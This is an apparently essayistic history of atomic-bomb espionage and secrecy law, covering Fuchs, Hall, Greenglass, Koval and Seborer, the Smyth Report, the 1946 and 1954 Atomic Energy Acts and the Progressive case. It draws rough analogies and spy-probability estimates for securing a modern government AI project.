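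Fuchs may not have confessed from conscience alone. The biographer Nancy Thorndike Greenspan writes that Skardon had led him to think he could stay at Harwell if he admitted what he had done, and Fuchs mentioned this choice in his signed statement. He followed legal advice not to raise it at his trial. On 1 March 1950 he pleaded guilty to four charges under the Official Secrets Act, in a hearing that took less than ninety minutes. The judge gave him the maximum sentence of fourteen years. The crime could not count as treason, which carried the death penalty, because the Soviet Union had been an ally. *What's the Context?* (2020), on the British government's history blog, describes the shock the case caused beyond British intelligence. Fuchs served nine years and then resumed his career in East Germany.

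According to the National Archives, Fuchs's conviction rested entirely on his confession, because the investigation had produced no evidence of his spying that could be used in court. If he had not confessed, he would probably have lost little more than his job and his security clearance.

### Why the security system did not stop him

British security had enough information to suspect Fuchs. MI5 had pre-war allegations that he was a communist, but when it reviewed them after he went to Harwell following the war, it found nothing incriminating. One officer, Michael Serpell, had argued in 1946 that Fuchs was no less of a danger because he was politically quiet. His colleagues ignored him, but he was right, because a spy would keep quiet just as a refugee who had lost interest in politics would.

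The British also kept their doubts from the Americans. In 1944, while Fuchs was in the United States, another MI5 officer wrote that it "would not appear desirable to mention his proclivities" to the authorities there. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had accepted a British assurance that security officers had cleared every member of the team. The same thing happened when Fuchs returned in November 1947. The British asked for clearance on 22 October, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had replaced the Army, granted it sixteen days later. Fuchs therefore got into three secret programmes because of one weak check in wartime Britain.

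Officials took a risk that made some sense when they cleared Fuchs in 1941. Britain had few theoretical physicists to spare, and many of the best were refugees from Hitler, some with left-wing pasts. A rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs might have excluded several loyal people and slowed the British project. The worse mistake was to treat the question as settled for the next eight years, while the secrets he could see became far more valuable.

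Compartmentalisation failed for a different reason, according to Los Alamos historian Alan Carr in *Oscar Seborer* (2020): the laboratory applied it much less strictly to its scientific staff, including Fuchs. He attended technical meetings that brought the divisions together, and he knew at least something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. He also understood uranium separation from his time in New York. Carr calls this combination of knowledge nearly unique among senior researchers.

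The rules therefore did little about the people who could do the most harm. The Army probably couldn't have avoided this at Los Alamos, because someone had to understand how the parts of the bomb fitted together. Theorists were especially hard to confine, as Peierls had pointed out when he hired Fuchs.

### Hall, Greenglass, Koval and Seborer

Theodore Hall came to Los Alamos from Harvard at eighteen and worked as a junior scientist on the plutonium bomb. In the autumn of 1944, while on leave in New York, he sought out Soviet contacts and offered them information. Half a century later, he said he had feared what an American monopoly on the bomb might lead to. Hall and Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence separate accounts of the plutonium bomb, and neither man knew about the other.

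Venona identified Hall too. The FBI questioned him in 1951, he admitted nothing, and he never stood trial. The public learned about him only in 1995, when the US government released the decrypted cables. By then he had spent decades as a respected scientist in Cambridge.

David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos who made parts for experiments on the plutonium bomb, had far less access. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a group of Soviet sources in New York, recruited him through Greenglass's wife. Both Greenglasses were communists, like Rosenberg. Soviet intelligence made a serious blunder by having Gold carry material from both Greenglass and Fuchs. Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold in May 1950, and Gold led it to Greenglass in June. Greenglass testified against Rosenberg and his sister Ethel, Rosenberg's wife. He served nine and a half years in prison, and the government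 executed both Rosenbergs in 1953.

George Koval was a trained agent before he saw any atomic secrets. He grew up in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932 and studied chemistry in Moscow. The GRU sent him back to the United States in 1940. The US Army drafted him and assigned him to the Manhattan Project because he had technical training. He monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, where the job took him around much of the site, and later at an Ohio plant that made material for the bomb. He returned to the Soviet Union in 1948. The public heard of him in 2007, when President Putin gave him a posthumous award.

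Historians identified the fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) pieced his story together from a few dozen pages scattered through tens of thousands in the FBI's files. Seborer came from a New York family with many ties to the Communist Party. He had studied electrical engineering, so the Army sent him first to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to Los Alamos. His contact was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trading company in New York.

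In August 1949 the commander of the Navy laboratory where Seborer worked recommended removing him as a security risk. A review board overturned the recommendation on 29 August, the day the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Investigators had found that Seborer had communist relatives and friends, but they had found no sign of spying. In 1951 he left for Europe with his brother, his brother's wife and her mother, and by 1952 they were all in the Soviet bloc.

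The FBI found out in 1954 and 1955, when Needleman talked about the Seborer brothers to Jack Childs, a communist official who was secretly an informant. Childs and his own brother were the FBI's most valuable sources on the party's dealings with Moscow. An energetic investigation of Seborer might have exposed the Childs brothers, so agents asked only a few careful questions. Seborer died in Moscow in 2015 without having been publicly accused.

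How much Seborer gave away is unclear. Needleman wrote, on paper he then burned, that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But in a 1947 message, Soviet intelligence described his group as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have supplied the GRU before another Soviet agency took the group over, and they point to a Soviet decoration he received in 1964. A 2020 newspaper report claimed that his knowledge probably surpassed that of the other Los Alamos spies. Carr convincingly rejects this. Seborer worked on electrical components and would have known nothing about making plutonium or enriching uranium. Compartmentalisation seems to have worked reasonably well on both him and Greenglass.

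Money played little part in the spying. Dick White, a later head of MI5, called Fuchs's motives "relatively speaking pure" and described him as a scientist angry that Britain and America were withholding information from an ally. Someone who spies from conviction doesn't run up debts or start spending too much, so he gives investigators fewer clues. Fuchs's left-wing politics would have been a weak clue, because many young scientists had been on the left in the 1930s and very few of them became spies.

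### How much time the spying saved

The first Soviet bomb was, in MI5's words, "effectively a copy" of the American plutonium design. The Soviet Union might still have built a bomb without spies, and estimates of the time the spies saved range from about one to three years.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported in 1951 that four men had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least eighteen months. They were Fuchs, Greenglass, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, who had spied in Canada, and Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had secretly gone to the Soviet Union in 1950. The committee had no access to Soviet records and didn't know about Hall, Koval or Seborer, and nobody has proved that Pontecorvo was a spy.

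After his arrest, Fuchs estimated that his information had saved the Soviets several years, and at another point he put the effect of his material alone at one year or more. He also told his questioners that the speed of the Soviet success had astonished him, because he had expected the Soviets to lack the engineers and industry to build such large plants so quickly. He evidently didn't know much about the programme he had helped, which is a reason to treat his estimates with caution.

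The historian David Holloway drew on Soviet archives and memoirs that became available in the 1990s for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). He thought the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that the intelligence saved two or three years. Carr quotes Yuli Khariton, the scientist in charge of Soviet weapons design, as saying that the whole Soviet people should be grateful for the "vast amount of information" Fuchs provided. Khariton also stressed his own colleagues' achievements. In 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and considerably more powerful than their copy of the American one.

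The 1951 test is probably the best evidence for the length of the delay, but it's weak. The designers had already built and exploded one bomb, so they were in a better position than they would have been on their own. On the other hand, copying the American weapon had taken people and time away from the Soviet design.

#### A third-party check

Lavrenti Beria, the former secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, used his spies and his scientists to check each other. He didn't entirely trust either group, and the spies might have been passing on deliberate falsehoods. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the research, read the stolen documents himself and used them to decide which questions his colleagues should pursue. Most of those colleagues didn't know the documents existed.

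This way of working wasted part of the benefit, because Soviet laboratories repeated measurements that the Americans had already made. But it also let Kurchatov catch errors early and avoid some dead ends. The biggest gain may have come before Fuchs reached Los Alamos, when intelligence drew Kurchatov's attention to plutonium. Soviet scientists had ideas of their own and could have produced another design, but the leadership chose the American one for the first test because it had already worked and failure would have been dangerous for everyone involved.

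#### Uranium

A bomb needs both a design and fissile material, and a country has to wait for whichever comes later. If M is the date when the material is ready and D is the date when the design is ready, the date of the first bomb is

T = max(M, D)

Suppose that the Soviet Union would have had enough plutonium in 1949 with or without its spies. Stealing a bomb design would then have saved two years if Soviet scientists would otherwise have finished their own in 1951, but no time if they would have finished it in 1948. Fuchs himself made essentially this argument, saying that his information had allowed the Soviets to have the weapon design ready by the time the material was.

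Historians who doubt the importance of the spying stress the supply of uranium. The Soviet Union had very little at the start, and the amount it could get largely set the pace of the programme. In 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany. Kurchatov later told Khariton that the find had saved about a year. If he was right, it saved roughly as much time as the lower estimates for Fuchs.

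The spies also affected M. Fuchs at first told his questioners he had given the Soviets nothing to speed up plutonium production, then conceded that his data could have helped if they had another source on the process. The Soviets also had his work on gaseous diffusion. Still, their engineers had to find the ore, purify it and build the reactors, and they explored some methods that the wartime Americans had not developed, such as separating uranium in gas centrifuges. The most reasonable guess seems to be that the intelligence saved them one to two years. I would be surprised if anyone could make that much more precise, because no record can show what Kurchatov's team would have done without it.

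### The hydrogen bomb

Fuchs's part in the Soviet hydrogen bomb is more doubtful. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, in which light nuclei join together. In 1946 the leading American design was known as the Super. Fuchs knew it well. He attended a conference on it at Los Alamos that April, and a month later he and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a secret patent on a design of their own. From 1947 on he gave Feklisov what he knew, which he described as a confused picture.

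The Super didn't work, and new calculations led the Americans to abandon it in early 1950, around the time of Fuchs's arrest. They found a successful approach only in 1951, so Fuchs couldn't have given it away. Hans Bethe, who had been Fuchs's superior at Los Alamos, argued in 1952 that nobody had understood enough about the hydrogen bomb by mid-1946 for the information Fuchs passed on to be useful. Most scholars agree. Soviet scientists also studied the Super and found that it didn't work.

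According to German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist, the patent by Fuchs and von Neumann contained an early form of an idea that later proved central to the successful design. Nobody in either country, including Fuchs and von Neumann, realised at the time how close it was to the right answer. Goncharov doesn't think the patent helped the Soviet effort. A stolen document is of little use to people who can't tell which part of it matters, and Soviet scientists reached the working principle independently several years later.

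### How likely is a spy?

Los Alamos offers a rough way to estimate how often people with secret access spy for a foreign state. Assume that 5,000 people worked there for 2.5 years. This makes 12,500 person-years, so four known spies give a rate of

r = 4 / 12,500 = 0.00032

or about 3 for every 10,000 person-years. Now imagine a state AI project in which 2,000 people have access to secrets for three years, or 6,000 person-years in all. At the Los Alamos rate the expected number of spies is 0.00032 × 6,000 = 1.92. If people turn to spying independently of each other, the chance of at least one is

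P = 1 − e^(−1.92) ≈ 85%

The figure of 5,000 is only an assumption. Los Alamos grew from a few hundred people in 1943 to several thousand by the end of the war, so no single headcount is correct. The payroll total that Wellerstein found, 125,310 people in June 1944, is documented, but it covers the whole Manhattan Project. The result depends heavily on which number goes in:

| Spies counted | People (for 2.5 years) | Spies per 10,000 person-years | Chance of at least one among 2,000 people in three years |
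|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at Los Alamos | 2,500 | 6.4 | 98% |
| 4 at Los Alamos | 5,000 | 3.2 | 85% |
| 4 at Los Alamos | 10,000 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 2 at Los Alamos, as publicly known before 1995 | 5,000 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 5 in the whole project, including Koval | 125,310 | 0.16 | 9% |

The last row uses the documented headcount, but it is the least useful because most of those people had no secret worth stealing. The row also leaves out some known sources elsewhere in the project. Los Alamos is the better comparison for a government that wants to know the risk at the centre of an AI programme, even though the headcount there is less certain.

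Someone doing the Los Alamos calculation in 1994 would have counted two spies, but historians now count four. There may have been an undiscovered fifth, and for that reason the rate is more likely to be too low than too high. The estimate is also imprecise because four is a small count. The usual 95% range for a count of four is about 1.1 to 10.2, which, with 5,000 people, puts the chance of at least one spy between 41% and 99%.

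The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Greenglass and Seborer both became spies through their families. When spies come in clusters, the formula understates both the chance that a project has none and the chance that a project with any spies has several.

The 1940s were also unusual. All the known Los Alamos spies sympathised with the Soviet Union, which was fighting on the American side and which many educated people then saw as the main enemy of fascism. No government today is likely to attract so many volunteers among its rival's scientists. A government might instead use money, or threats against relatives at home, but the Los Alamos cases are not evidence of how often these methods succeed.

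The number of spies is a poor measure of the damage. If only Fuchs is counted, the rate falls to 0.8 per 10,000 person-years, and the chance of at least one spy among the 2,000 people falls to 38%. But Fuchs belonged to a fairly small group of scientists with broad access, and the rate within that group was much higher. An AI project that gave all 2,000 people broad access to its secrets would therefore face a risk higher than 38%.

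#### Leaks to the public

A better-known model estimates the risk that a secret becomes public. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that thousands of scientists could not have faked the Moon landings or invented climate change without someone giving them away. In his model each of N people has a small chance p of exposing the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that it has come out after t years is

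L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was. For the surveillance programme, with 30,000 people over six years, this gives about 4 leaks per million person-years. The Tuskegee figure is almost the same, while the FBI figure is 245 per million, about sixty times as high.

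For 2,000 people over three years, the lowest rate implies a 2% chance of public exposure and the highest implies 69%. This range is too wide to help much in planning a secret project. The low figure is also partly due to Grimes counting the entire staff of the National Security Agency. He thought far fewer knew about the programme, but he wanted assumptions that favoured the conspirators. The count of 125,310 Manhattan Project employees presents the same difficulty.

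The paper also contained a mathematical error. A reader pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), that the formula goes wrong when the number of people changes over time. Some of the curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. The error did not affect the results for groups of constant size, on which Grimes had based his conclusions. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids the problem by adding up the risk over time. Another reader objected that three cases, one of them so far from the others, could not support a general value for p. This objection seems more serious to me.

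Drawing on the philosopher David Coady, Hagen (2022) further objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the secrets people have kept successfully, so a leak rate based only on exposed secrets is a poor guide to secrets in general. Such a rate will tend to be too high, although undetected spies bias the Los Alamos estimate downward. Hagen also notes that many secrets need to last only until their keepers have achieved their purpose.

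Spying is also harder for a government to respond to than a public leak, because a spy tries to hide the loss. When a secret appears in a newspaper, the government knows at once and can change its plans. American and British officials took about seven years to discover Fuchs's spying, and the FBI first heard about Seborer's some eight years after he had left Los Alamos.

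## The law that made atomic information secret

While Klaus Fuchs was passing the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, the US Army was preparing to publish a book about the project. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the bomb, wrote it at General Groves's request. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the Smyth Report, came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. A year later Congress passed a law making nearly all other information on atomic energy secret.

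### What the Smyth Report gave away

Groves thought publishing some of the information would help him guard the rest. Reporters would soon be questioning thousands of people who had worked on the bomb. With the report in print, those people could discuss anything it contained and nothing else. In a foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more would face severe penalties under the Espionage Act. He also wanted the report to name the people who deserved credit, because he thought this would make them less likely to talk.

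Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, agreed on rules for what to release. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be of real use to scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from what they knew and from the project's success.
- It had no real bearing on the production of bombs.
- Fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

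The last condition was a rough test of whether a rival could rediscover the information independently. It makes sense to release what a rival could soon find out anyway, but the rule was applied to each fact separately. A rival who needed a hundred such facts would save far more than one year's work.

Under these rules Smyth could include most of the nuclear physics. Groves kept out the metallurgy, much of the chemistry and everything about how the weapon worked. In a 2008 dissertation, the historian Rebecca Press Schwartz argued that this selection led the public to see the bomb as an achievement of physicists, when most of the effort had been industrial. It may also have encouraged politicians to believe in a single scientific secret that they could keep. In his article for the Federation of American Scientists, Wellerstein lists this belief among the mistaken assumptions behind American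 policy after the war, along with the idea that the monopoly would last.

The Soviet Union had a Russian translation of the Smyth Report typeset by mid-November 1945 and printed about 30,000 copies. Igor Kurchatov could give the report to every engineer on the project, unlike the stolen documents, which he could not show to most of his colleagues. When Soviet scientists ran into obstacles, they consulted it to see how the Americans had dealt with similar ones. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear scientist, later called its details invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because they showed which lines of research could succeed. He still thought the United States had been right to publish, since complete silence would have led to leaks.

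The Army also tried to take back a sentence in the first version, which said that waste products had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. Some fission products absorb neutrons strongly enough to shut down a chain reaction, which engineers call poisoning. Groves had the sentence cut from the edition that Princeton University Press printed that autumn. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version included the missing sentence word for word, as Wellerstein describes on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog. In 1948 Arnold Kramish, who compared the editions for the American authorities, concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had gone through the text in great detail, and the Army's cut had shown that specialist that the sentence was important.

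Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, called the report "a serious breach of security" in 1947. It probably helped the Soviet programme, though it gave less detail about the weapon than Fuchs did. Whether withholding it would have been better depends on how much the thousands of participants would then have told the newspapers, which nobody can know.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

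Congress could have chosen a much more open law. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to draw a line between the two. In February 1946 the public learned that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of a spy ring. Groves privately told senators that one of the spies, Alan Nunn May, had passed on information about the Manhattan Project. Congress toughened the bill and changed the title of its section on information from "Dissemination" to "Control". President Truman signed it on 1 August.

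The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, used all five forms of state control:

- The government owned all fissile material in the country, and every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.
- Companies could run those plants under contract, but had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract without permission.
- The government could requisition uranium ore, land and patents, as long as it paid compensation.
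- Anyone who handled uranium after it left the ground needed a licence, except for unimportant quantities. The FBI had to investigate people before they could see secret data.
- Most information about atomic energy became Restricted Data.

Congress gave these powers to an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission took over the Army's plants, materials and weapons. The armed forces could appeal to the President if they thought a decision harmed their interests, and in time they got much of what they wanted. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military had custody of nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward, but could not use one without presidential authority.

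Americans had rarely seen state ownership on this scale in peacetime. But the government already owned the plants, so Congress nationalised little and mostly prevented a private industry from starting.

The patent rules had the same purpose. A patent normally gives an inventor the right to exclude others in return for publishing how the invention works. Congress wanted neither private control nor publication, so it banned patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, and cancelled existing ones with compensation. Anyone who made a discovery useful for these purposes had to describe it either to the commission, usually within 60 days, or in a patent application. Inventors could ask the commission for an award instead of a patent.

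The penalties for disclosing Restricted Data depended on intent. A court could impose death or life imprisonment only if the person meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended that sentence. Someone who meant only to help a foreign nation faced up to twenty years in prison. Someone who had reason to believe the data would harm the country or help another faced up to ten.

### Born secret

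Restricted Data covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the commission decided it could safely release. Unlike information in most fields, this data was secret without an official having to classify it.

Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, without any official decision, which is why lawyers call it born secret. A physicist with no government job and no access to secret documents could calculate something at home that turned out to be Restricted Data. The physicist could legally do the calculation but could not pass the result to anyone without authorisation, and in principle might not even be allowed to keep it.

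Congress went this far because a new discovery might be so dangerous that it had to be secret even before an official noticed it. But the law was an odd response to the spy scandal that had helped produce it. Nunn May and Fuchs had both had official access, and the Act addressed people like them through background checks. The born-secret doctrine mainly extended the law to people who had never had access to official secrets.

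Officials often got what they wanted by asking. In March 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut part of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and they did.

The government later made the doctrine less automatic in practice. Under rules issued in 1998, the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary had to decide personally and in writing before the department treated privately produced information as Restricted Data. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a method of separating uranium with lasers. Quist points out that such rules fit awkwardly with the Act. If the Act makes the information secret automatically, officials have no power to classify it and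 can only recognise that it is Restricted Data or release it.

### Shutting out Britain

The new law also applied to allies, even the British, whose scientists had helped design the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to keep cooperating after the war, but most of the legislators who wrote the Act had not seen the agreement. They banned exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any country until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. They restricted information on weapons even more tightly.

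Britain then made its own bomb. It passed its own Atomic Energy Act in November 1946, and in January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build the bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led its design. The American law had kept documents from the British, but Penney and his colleagues could still use what they remembered. Britain tested the bomb off the coast of Western Australia in October 1952.

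Congress relaxed the ban in stages. A 1951 amendment allowed the President to share some data on reactors and on the production of fissile material if the National Security Council recommended it in writing. Full cooperation with Britain on weapons resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. So secrecy led the allies to duplicate a good deal of work, and it did not stop Britain from becoming a nuclear power.

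### How long the monopoly was supposed to last

Advocates of strict secrecy expected it to delay other countries' atomic bombs for a long time. Groves, who had more experience of building atomic plants than anyone, gave some of the longest estimates. He told a Senate committee that the Soviet Union would need 20 to 60 years, according to Time's *World War III Preview*. In December 1945 he said at a public meeting that the bomb was a problem for "our grandchildren".

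Groves based this partly on what industrialists had told him. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the testimony of James Rafferty of Union Carbide, which ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. The plant separated uranium by pumping it as a gas through more than five million specially made barriers. Rafferty thought the Soviets would need five years to develop the barrier and at least ten to build such a plant without American knowledge. Groves also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers.

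Many scientists expected a much shorter monopoly. They had met leading Soviet physicists between the wars and thought them as capable as those at Los Alamos, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run the civilian side of the wartime work, warned the Secretary of War in September 1944 that a capable country could match America's progress to date in three or four years. The United States was then about ten months from its first test, so their estimate implied a rival bomb in 1948 or 1949. Irving Langmuir of General Electric, who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, thought a Soviet bomb might take three years.

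| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1948 or 1949, for any capable country |
| Szilard | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Groves | 1945 | 1965 at the earliest |
| Langmuir | 1946 | possibly 1949 |
| Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | about 1951, for any of several countries |
| An engineer in *Look* magazine | 1948 | 1954 |
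| CIA | July 1949 | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. The historian Houghton writes that American intelligence was shocked when it found out in September. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had expected a Soviet bomb in the mid-to-late 1950s. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) credits only the Air Force with getting the date right.

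Spying explains only a small part of the error in Groves's forecast. If spies saved the Soviets one or two years, an independent Soviet bomb would have come in 1950 or 1951, about when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected it and at least fourteen years before Groves did. Groves had also ruled out spying as an excuse when he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* in June 1948 that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within ten years even if the United States had sent them its complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. The Soviets, who had stolen a large part of the blueprints, built one within about four years of that day.

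His main mistake was probably asking how long a rival would take to repeat the hardest thing the Americans had done. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium from a reactor, so it didn't depend on the barriers that had worried Rafferty. To keep a technology from others, a state has to block every workable route to it.

### Opening reactors to business

By the early 1950s the government had a commercial reason to loosen its control. American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, but the law made it illegal to own the fuel and kept most of the technical knowledge from them. From 1951 the commission let some firms study reactor data, and by December 1954 the programme had grown to eighteen study groups. President Eisenhower also wanted to offer peaceful nuclear technology to friendly countries, a policy he announced at the United Nations in December 1953 as Atoms for Peace.

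The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. It also made data easier to declassify. The Atomic Energy Commission had been able to release information only if doing so would not adversely affect national security. Now it could release anything that posed no "undue risk", which left more room for judgement. In 1955 the commission began issuing permits that gave businesses access to Restricted Data on civilian uses.

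Quist identifies a more basic change in what Congress would accept. The 1946 law had treated helping other countries with reactors as helping them with bombs. The 1954 law allowed such help and relied on safeguards to stop countries from diverting the technology to weapons. But power reactors also produce plutonium, so the United States implicitly accepted that some of the countries it helped might build weapons.

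Information on weapons stayed as secret as before. Congress added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data and left the born-secret doctrine unchanged. The US government had controlled all of atomic energy for only eight years when it began to open part of the field to private industry. It did so because companies and allies wanted the technology.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory tested how much protection the remaining secrecy gave, by examining whether a small country, the "Nth" to get the bomb, could design one without access to secrets. In all, the laboratory hired three young physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. It asked them to design an explosive that was powerful enough to matter militarily and that a small nation could build in small numbers. They could use only unclassified sources,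 with basic help from the laboratory on computing and technical matters.

The Nth Country Experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967 and took three person-years of work. The participants chose an implosion bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the fissile material until it can sustain a fast chain reaction. This was a harder design than firing one piece of uranium into another. The laboratory's report is heavily censored, but its weapons experts apparently judged the design credible.

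Under the rules of 1945, the government could consider publishing a fact if fifteen scientists could discover it in a year. Three newcomers had now designed a bomb in three person-years, a fifth of that effort. The comparison is a little unfair to Groves, because two decades of declassification and physics teaching had made the newcomers' job easier. They also knew from the start that implosion worked, which the designers at Los Alamos had to find out.

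The experiment involved only designing a bomb. Nobody had to mine uranium, run a reactor or machine plutonium, and nobody built or tested the bomb. The result is good evidence that secrecy about basic weapon design was no longer much of an obstacle, but it is no evidence that a small country could have produced the fissile material.

Hydrogen bombs seemed harder to design. George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded. In February 1979 one of his contacts showed him a draft magazine article that apparently contained one. Rathjens asked the magazine not to publish it, and when the editors refused, he sent it to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's control of Restricted Data.

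### The Progressive case

The author was Howard Morland, the writer without a clearance who had pieced together the secret of the hydrogen bomb. He had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he toured weapons plants with the department's permission, interviewed employees and read public sources. He concluded that radiation from an exploding fission bomb compresses a separate stage containing the fusion fuel. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, wanted to print his conclusion to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons.

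In March 1979 the government asked a federal court to block publication. An order that forbids publication in advance, instead of punishing it afterwards, is called a prior restraint. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

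The government argued that this case was different because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed courts to issue such orders, and because the article dealt with a current weapon rather than past decisions. It added that the United States had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help other states get the bomb. Morland's claim that he had done the work himself did not matter, the government said, because the information was born secret. The magazine replied that the information was already public, and that the Act was unconstitutional if it did allow prior restraint.

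Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He found that publication could cause grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm, which was roughly the standard that had emerged from the Pentagon Papers case. The government had claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk that more countries would get hydrogen bombs, or get them sooner. Warren relied on how bad the worst outcome would be. Wrongly stopping the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, in which "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot".

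This reasoning is understandable but hard to limit. A judge who lets the worst imaginable outcome decide the case, without asking how much publication changes its probability, could suppress almost anything about a sufficiently dangerous technology. The probability was also in dispute. Theodore Postol, of the government's Argonne laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive the information from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the hydrogen bomb's inventors. A researcher for the magazine's side then found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren ruled that the mistake did not make the contents public.

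The lawsuit also revealed information. Several Argonne scientists wrote to a senator to complain that the government's sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was essentially right. The department classified their letter, but a student newspaper at Berkeley printed it. Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected facts about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter describing a hydrogen bomb. The department tried to suppress that letter too, but a small Wisconsin newspaper published it on 16 September 1979.

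The government dropped its case because there was no longer much to protect, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue. The injunction had lasted about six months. A year later, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone for the disclosures.

### What the courts have left open

No appeals court ruled on Warren's decision. It was a preliminary order from a single trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow it. According to Quist, the case was also the only time the government had gone to court to enforce Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply. It therefore remains unclear whether the government can constitutionally stop people from publishing dangerous information they have worked out themselves, or whether facts can remain Restricted Data when anyone can assemble them from a library. On appeal the government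 went further and argued that the First Amendment did not protect "technical data" at all, but the judges never had to decide that question.

These questions would matter if a government tried to make AI research born secret. The investor Marc Andreessen said in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had raised a similar idea with him, telling him that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. This is only one side's account of a private conversation, and the remark he describes is far from a draft law.

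A law modelled on the 1946 Act would have to define the secret data, perhaps as everything about training models above a certain size. In 1946 the government had paid for most of the knowledge it was restricting, and its contractors' employees were already used to secrecy. Today private companies produce much of the knowledge about AI, university researchers publish a great deal of it, and many of the people involved live outside the United States. American law could not stop those abroad from using what they already know to continue the work.

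The First Amendment objection is also stronger for AI than it was for the hydrogen bomb. Morland's design had one obvious use, whereas a better way to train a model can help a hospital as well as a weapons programme. The government would struggle to show that publishing such a method would cause direct and immediate harm. It might have a stronger case for restricting model weights, because it could argue that a file that performs tasks when run is more like a machine than an article. That argument wouldn't help much with algorithmic secrets, which are more like an article.

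## A. Q. Khan and the spread of centrifuge technology

In the 1960s the US government pressed its allies to keep gas centrifuges secret, and the Netherlands classified them. But in 1975 the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan left an Amsterdam firm knowing enough about Dutch and German centrifuges to start an enrichment programme in Pakistan. He later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

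### A smaller way to enrich uranium

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins very fast. Uranium goes in as a gas, and the spinning pushes slightly more of the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall, so the gas near the centre contains a little more uranium-235. Each machine separates the two only slightly, so a plant passes the gas through many of them in turn.

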